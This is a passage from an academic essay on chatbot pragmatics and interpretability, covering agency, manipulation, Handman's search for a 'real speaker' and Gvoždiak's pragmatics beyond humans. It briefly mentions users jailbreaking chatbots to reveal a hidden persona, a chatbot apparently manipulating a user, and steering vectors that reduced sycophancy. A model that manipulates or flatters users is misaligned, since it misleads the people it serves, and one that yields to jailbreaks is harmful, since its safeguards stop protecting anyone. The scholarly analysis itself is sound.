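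An anthropologist might answer that they had found a prediction and its effects, and that calling this "manipulation" treats the chatbot as the kind of participant people hold responsible. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) similarly describe agency as emerging from social interaction and varying with the observer. They add that companies may gain from persuading the public that a model is an agent, since blame can then fall on the model instead of its developers.

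The internal finding is still relevant, though the warning about blame is sensible. People who suspect that someone manipulated them want to know what that person expected and was trying to achieve. Because they judge manipulation partly by the speaker's expectations and aims, evidence about a model's predictions would help them judge whether it had manipulated them, even if it did not settle the question.

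Other social meanings refer much less to anyone's inner state. Suppose two colleagues speak formally to each other until one tries the casual *akete kurenai?* If the other answers in kind and they carry on that way, they are on casual terms, and we can tell this from how they talk without looking inside either of them. The argument from interaction is therefore much stronger for closeness and standing than for deception or manipulation, and a general claim that meaning is or isn't inside the model hides this difference.

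The comparison with people is also limited. The colleagues will probably remember the next day that they are on casual terms, but Castelle notes that current models do not update their weights with every interaction. A chatbot can continue a new relationship only while the earlier conversation remains in its input, or if the developer stores notes about it and supplies them later. Researchers looking for the relationship in the weights would find at most a general ability to behave as if there were one.

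### Looking for the real speaker

Roose's questions about a shadow self invited the chatbot to reveal someone behind the polite assistant. Courtney Handman, who also contributed to the *Language Machines* issue, studies this search for a hidden speaker. In the abstract of *The chatbot's real self*, a draft that the Language Machines network (2025) circulated for its reading group, Handman writes that chatbots are extremely good at reproducing genres and making a text hang together, but lack a human-like grasp of what words mean in context, so the result is sometimes incoherent. Some users respond by looking for a real speaker underneath. Those who jailbreak a chatbot, or try to get around its safeguards, often hope to bring out this "truer" persona.

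Handman compares these users with participants in religious events who try to uncover a person's soul or the god possessing a speaker. On this account, chatbots seem to have hidden depths because they are flawed conversation partners.

Interpretability research could easily become another form of this search. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that makes a model talk like a jealous lover. Her experiment would show that the model can talk this way and that a particular change to its activations causes it to, but not that she has found Sydney inside it. The Skeptic and Judge vectors that reduced sycophancy worked in the same way, and nobody would say that the judge was the model's real self. An internal direction is better evidence about causes than a confession obtained by jailbreaking, because researchers can test it with an intervention, but it is no better as evidence that one of the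 model's many possible characters is the true one.

Handman's comparison doesn't count against explanations that don't assume a hidden speaker. For example, tracing how an apology depends on the wording of a request doesn't require a view about who is sorry.

### Should pragmatics change for machine speakers?

Some scholars think the theory needs to change as well as the methods. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that research on models' pragmatic abilities relies on theories with built-in assumptions about people. In Grice's theory, the hearer assumes that the speaker is cooperating and intends the hearer to recognise what she means. A system trained to predict text may have no such intention, and if it doesn't, the question of which implicature it intended has no answer.

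Gvoždiak prefers probabilistic pragmatics, particularly the rational speech act model, because it is about optimising communication and not about judging whether sentences are true, but this is only partly right. The rational speech act model includes a literal listener who does judge truth, and its speaker, like Grice's, is conceived as a person trying to inform someone. When Zheng and colleagues compared language models' answers as speakers with their answers as listeners, the two sets were not consistent in the way the theory requires. Probabilistic pragmatics has the advantage of specifying quantities that researchers can look for, but it needs the same evidence as any other theory to show that it describes a language model.

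A second criticism concerns what Gvoždiak calls substitutionalism, the habit of studying models as replacements for human speakers. Researchers who ask only whether a model matches people can miss how people change when they talk to it. Gvoždiak draws on human-machine communication, an approach that treats machines as possible participants in communication and not only as tools. Researchers using this approach ask what kind of partner an AI system is, how it affects people's view of their own roles, and what happens to the distinction between people and technology. Ilana Gershon keeps more of this distinction in her 2026 afterword, *Linguistic anthropology of AI*. She argues that the way people use their forms of communication to accomplish complex social tasks with others differs from the agency language models express.

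Gvoždiak's most useful idea for interpretability is "context frustration". Users can give models more and more context, but the models' understanding may not improve to match, so users have to build the situation for the model and for themselves. A student who wants help with a message to her professor may have to type that he is older, that they have met twice, and that he dislikes long emails. She would not have to say any of this to a person who knew them both, and she might never have put it into words.

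Experiments on activations also study how a model responds to a description of a relationship. Braun's honorific scenarios, for instance, stated who the listener was. In most conversations between people, the relationship shows in what they have said to each other before, and a model that handles a description well might still miss it there.

Ji (2025), in *A Metasemantic-Metapragmatic Framework for Taxonomizing Multimodal Communicative Alignment*, similarly complains that cognitive and computational modelling in general concentrates on rule-like meaning and neglects the ability to move between rules and social associations. For example, an upside-down figure can look like science fiction, and the custom of dressing up for a wedding can become a rule that everyone dresses up. Ji classifies such moves but offers no test for them. The classification does suggest a type of example that few experiments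 include, in which a form starts with one kind of meaning and acquires another during the conversation.

Researchers can still use Grice's vocabulary without deciding whether the model intends anything. They can say that a reader will infer from "I'm going to the supermarket" that the milk has run out, and ask how a model produces or interprets the sentence. The revision would matter more if people began to interpret machines by different rules. For example, users who know that a chatbot apologises in every refusal may stop hearing the apology as regret, and "I'm sorry" could then conventionally mean something different from a machine than from a person.

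### Putting the transcript beside the activations

A study that answered both sides would need to record what people do with a model's turns and what the model computes as it produces them. The dashboard that Chen, Wu and colleagues tested did part of this. One man could compare the dresses the model was suggesting with its estimate that he was a woman. The two records were more informative together, since the suggestions might have come from a misunderstanding of his question and the estimate might have had no effect on the replies. But the dashboard tracked fixed attributes such as age and gender, not what a turn was doing, such as refusing or making up after a quarrel.

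Researchers could extend the method to conversational repair. They would record people using an open model for real tasks and save the model's activations at every turn. Conversation analysts, who would not see the activations, would mark each place where a user corrected the model, repeated a request or treated a reply as rude. Other researchers would then test whether the activations before each marked response predicted it better than a classifier that used only the words, since the words alone can reveal an obviously rude reply. Finally, they could rerun the conversation up to the model's reply, change the relevant activations, and give the new reply to other users.

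This would connect a difference inside the model with a difference in uptake. It would still not fully explain what the conversation meant, because the new users would lack the first user's history with the model, and people can reinterpret an exchange long after it ends.

Conversations between two models are a simpler way to test what the argument from interaction depends on. Castelle discusses Smallville, a simulated town from 2023 whose inhabitants were all run by ChatGPT. Each inhabitant started with a paragraph describing who they were, and everything they did or said to each other was text. Castelle thinks this somewhat resembles Abbott's view that repeated action produces the people or other entities who seem to be acting. Because all the inhabitants used the same model, they differed only in their text and the activations it produced.

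If researchers built such a town with an open model, they could record the activations on both sides of every conversation, along with every later reference to it. The objection that activations hold only one side's contribution would then no longer apply, and anyone who still thought social meaning was missing would have to say what else it requires. Birhane and McGann would probably answer that the inhabitants have no bodies and nothing at stake, so an inhabitant who takes offence and stops speaking to a neighbour won't be lonely afterwards.
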